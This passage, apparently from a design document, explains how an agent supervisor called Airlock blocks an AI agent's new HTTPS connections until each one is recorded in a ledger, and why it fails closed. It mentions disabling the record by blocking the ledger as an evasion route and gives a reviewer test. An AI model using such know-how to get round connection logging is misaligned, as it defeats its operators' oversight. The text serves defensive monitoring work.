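Waiting for a ledger also makes the agent depend on it. If the ledger is unavailable, an agent under Airlock's rule can't open new HTTPS connections, including those to its own model, so it soon stops working. The supervisor still shouldn't let connections through unrecorded, because an attacker could then turn off the record by blocking the ledger. For agents whose work can't stop, the operator can set up a second ledger in advance. The reviewer should cut the supervisor's link to the ledger during a test run and confirm that new connections fail, that the operator gets an alert, and that the agent can still save its work.
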